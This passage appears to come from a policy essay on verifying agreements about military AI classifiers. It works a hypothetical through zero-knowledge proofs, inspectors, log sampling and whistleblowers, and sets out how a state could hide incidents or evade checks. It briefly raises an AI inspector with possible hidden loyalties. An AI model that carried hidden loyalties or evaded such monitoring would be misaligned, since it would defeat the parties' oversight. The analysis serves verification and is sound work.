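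Ansari thinks zero-knowledge proofs need perhaps five to ten more years of research before companies can use them with their leading models. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) likewise describes the proofs as prohibitively demanding to compute and secure hardware as the efficient alternative. But Ansari was considering a proof for every answer a commercial model gives. Two states could wait overnight for the result of an annual test, so the proofs may be ready for that purpose considerably sooner.

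A score can itself reveal secrets. If State B received separate error rates for rain, fog and icing, it would quickly find the trigger conditions. State A would rather prove one overall rate, but this could hide the flaw. Mislabelling 30 per cent of airliners in conditions that affect 2 per cent of flights adds only 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate. State A could instead prove that the rate was below 2 per cent in every condition, without revealing the separate figures. It could do this only after the repair, because the claim would be false before then.

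The method also has two practical drawbacks. State A sees the test cases, so State B needs new recordings for the next test. The proof applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers, so State A would have to put that version in its batteries or show that the rounding made no difference.

### Inspection by a third party

The oldest solution is to have a neutral inspector, from a third country or an international body, examine State A's model, run State B's test and report only whether the model passed. States could arrange this now. The inspector could also visit a battery to check which model it was running. But the inspector would learn almost everything about the model, and State A would have to trust the inspector to keep it secret.

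Nuclear inspectors have tried to limit what they learn by using instruments that show only a green or a red light. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such measurements between 1996 and 2002. These covered only whether an object contained plutonium, whether it contained at least a certain mass of it, and the mix of isotopes. Glaser and colleagues explain that both sides find these instruments hard to accept, because the owner of the inspected object wants to be sure that the instrument can't leak secrets, and the inspector wants to be sure that nobody has tampered with it. Whoever keeps the instrument between visits could alter it.

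Rivals can at least test such instruments together before relying on them. Bucknall and colleagues cite the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. State A and State B could start with a classifier trained on civilian radar data and each try to cheat the other's procedure.

An AI system might eventually replace the human inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a system both sides trust could examine a model and report only its conclusion. The two states could then erase the system's memory, which they can't do with a person. But they would first have to agree that the system had no hidden loyalties, and nobody yet knows how to prove that.

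### Sampling the log

Even if State A proves every result it discloses, it may have left out the worst ones. To check its incident reports for completeness, State B could compare them with a random sample from the batteries' own logs:

1. Every day, State A sends State B a commitment to that day's log, so it can't edit the entries later.
2. Both states contribute to a random number that selects the entries, so neither can choose them.
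3. State A opens the selected entries, and an inspector checks whether each one that should have led to a report did so.

If State A arranges the log's hashes in a tree, which is a common method, it can prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by supplying about 20 hashes, without opening the rest of the log.

Suppose that State A wrongly left 5 per cent of logged events out of its reports. Each random draw has a 95 per cent chance of missing the omissions, so the chance that 45 draws find at least one is

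1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 90 per cent.

The number of draws depends heavily on the share of events that State A left out:

| Share of logged events wrongly left out | Draws for a 90% chance of finding one | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

The size of the log hardly matters. The inspector needs about 45 draws whether it has 10,000 entries or 10 million.

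But serious incidents usually make up much less than 5 per cent of events. If State A hid 20 near misses in a log of 100,000 entries, the inspector would need to read about 11,000 of them to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one. He would do better to draw only from entries in which the software labelled an aircraft as military and the crew did not fire. If there were 400 such entries, the 20 near misses would again make up 5 per cent, and 45 draws would be enough. The software must sort the entries automatically, because otherwise an officer could hide a near miss by filing it under routine maintenance.

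Repeated inspections also raise the chance of detection. If State A hides 1 per cent of events, 45 draws have a 36 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, but 45 draws every three months have an 84 per cent chance over a year. A single discovery may still reflect an honest mistake, so the two states should agree beforehand on what happens next, such as a second, larger sample.

### Events that nobody logged

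Sampling a log can't reveal events that were left out of it. If a crew switches off the recorder before a near miss, or State A keeps embarrassing events in a separate file, the inspector can read every entry and find nothing wrong. To detect such omissions, he needs some independent measure of how much the log should contain.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a measure for large AI data centres. Inspectors would use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the chips had done, then check that the total matched the declared work. An inspector of air-defence batteries could similarly compare the log with the radar's running hours. If a sealed meter showed 6,000 hours and the log covered 5,700, State A would have to explain the other 300. But a near miss lasts a few minutes, so small errors in the meter could easily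 hide it.

Power meters are one of six layers of checking that Baker and colleagues describe, along with security features in chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. In their RAND working paper, which had not gone through formal peer review, they conclude that these layers could eventually give states confidence in one another's compliance. They also warn that states could probably evade the checks on chips and data centres until engineers make substantial progress. A state that cheats will look for the weakest part of the system, so even an excellent check on declared models achieves little if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

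Whistleblowers can reveal events that were never logged. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful because their success depends heavily on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A simple calculation supports their caution. If each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of speaking out in a given year, a secret shared by 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of coming out that year, while one shared by ten has a less than 10 per cent chance. Training a huge model takes hundreds of staff, but a battery crew and its commander could number fewer than ten.

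Intelligence agencies can look for hidden incidents without the other state's permission. However, they may find evidence only by luck, and it is hard to share without exposing its source. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. That discovery made later Iraqi denials harder to believe, even when true.

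For air defence, the most useful remedy is probably for State B to detect events itself. When a battery prepares to fire, it may switch on a guidance radar that State B's receivers can pick up. If State B detects one such event in ten and State A has hidden 30, the chance that State B detected at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. State B could then ask State A to open the log for that minute. State A doesn't know which events State B detected, so it takes a risk with every one it hides. But State B would learn nothing about mistakes that the crew caught before switching on the radar. It would also reveal something about its receivers by asking about a particular minute.

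### Monitoring that exposes too much

All these checks would be simple if State B could go anywhere and read anything. States refuse such access because of a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the monitored state would rather comply. It must also not give the monitoring state so large a military advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own forces. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

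An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose State B gets the fix after promising to keep a human check on every target. It would gain 4 units by secretly dropping the check and lose 6 if State A caught it. If the chance of being caught is p, State B keeps its promise when 6p is at least 4(1 − p), so p must be at least 40 per cent. But State A would also learn from the inspections where the batteries are and how they work. Suppose this knowledge would be worth 15p units to State A in an attack, and State A would lose 5 units by attacking. State B is safe only if 15p is no more than 5, so p must be no more than 33 per cent. No value of p meets both conditions, so no agreement is possible.

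The tools in this section could change that result. If sealed tests and random samples halved what State A learned without changing its chance of catching State B cheating, the knowledge would be worth only 7.5p, and State B would be safe at monitoring levels up to 67 per cent. The two states could then agree on any level between 40 and 67 per cent. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

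Their historical cases fit this argument fairly well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared they would reveal its weaknesses, while France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor alone. Three sets of cases can't show how often this conflict has prevented agreements, although their arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

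Domestic politics, as well as secrecy, influences what states accept. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make rivals more willing to agree. Rivals that previously relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception tend to choose intensive verification. A new government in State B might therefore give State A an answer that the previous government would not have given.

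New tools help most with information inside a computer. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide a model's parameters, and secure hardware can hide the test as well, but neither can hide a battery's position from an inspector who visits it. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated" because they are in the same place as what the inspector came to see. Almost everything about a battery is a secret of this kind, while a civilian data centre has some, such as its security arrangements.

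### Why classified military systems are the hardest case

Most verification methods designed for large commercial models would not detect a military classifier. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and note that small models may be enough for narrow military uses. A radar classifier might run on a single computer in a truck, where power meters in a data centre would not detect it.

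The software is also easy to change. Andrew Fishberg (2025) points out in *On the Horizon*, a collection of papers on nuclear policy, that algorithms have no isotopic signature and that people can copy or alter software instantly. An inspector who checked a battery in the morning couldn't be sure what it was running in the afternoon. Secure hardware in every battery could continuously report which model it was running, but air forces would be very reluctant to install a device that sent signed messages to the enemy, because hackers might use the connection and the signals might give away the battery's position.

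A state may find even a truthful result about its model too valuable to share, whereas a commercial developer usually wants customers to know how reliable its product is. If State A proved how often its batteries mistook airliners for military aircraft, State B would be reassured about its passengers but would also learn something about how well the batteries would perform in a war. State A could limit the proof to civilian aircraft, but an enemy might then make its bombers look more like civilian planes.

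Secrecy laws also make it harder to verify a disclosure. An officer who told a foreign government about a hidden near miss would probably go to prison, so a whistleblower programme would need a legal exception that few defence ministries would accept. A neutral inspector would need access to classified material, and each state would suspect that the other had recruited him.

State A can warn State B about the flaw without solving any of these problems, because State B can test its own batteries in private. But State A needs verification if it offers the fix in return for State B's promise to keep the human check. Under the earlier invented figures, State A gains 0.5 units a year if State B keeps the promise and loses 0.5 if State B breaks it. Even before counting the one-off loss from exposing its own weaknesses, State A should make the exchange only if it thinks State B is more likely than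 not to comply.

An inspector could sample 45 alarms from State B's logs and check that a person had confirmed each one, but an operator can press the button without looking at the screen. The inspector would want to know how many seconds passed between each alarm and its confirmation, to judge whether the operator had really checked it. State B would refuse to tell him, because an attacker could use the same figure to work out how long the battery takes to fire.
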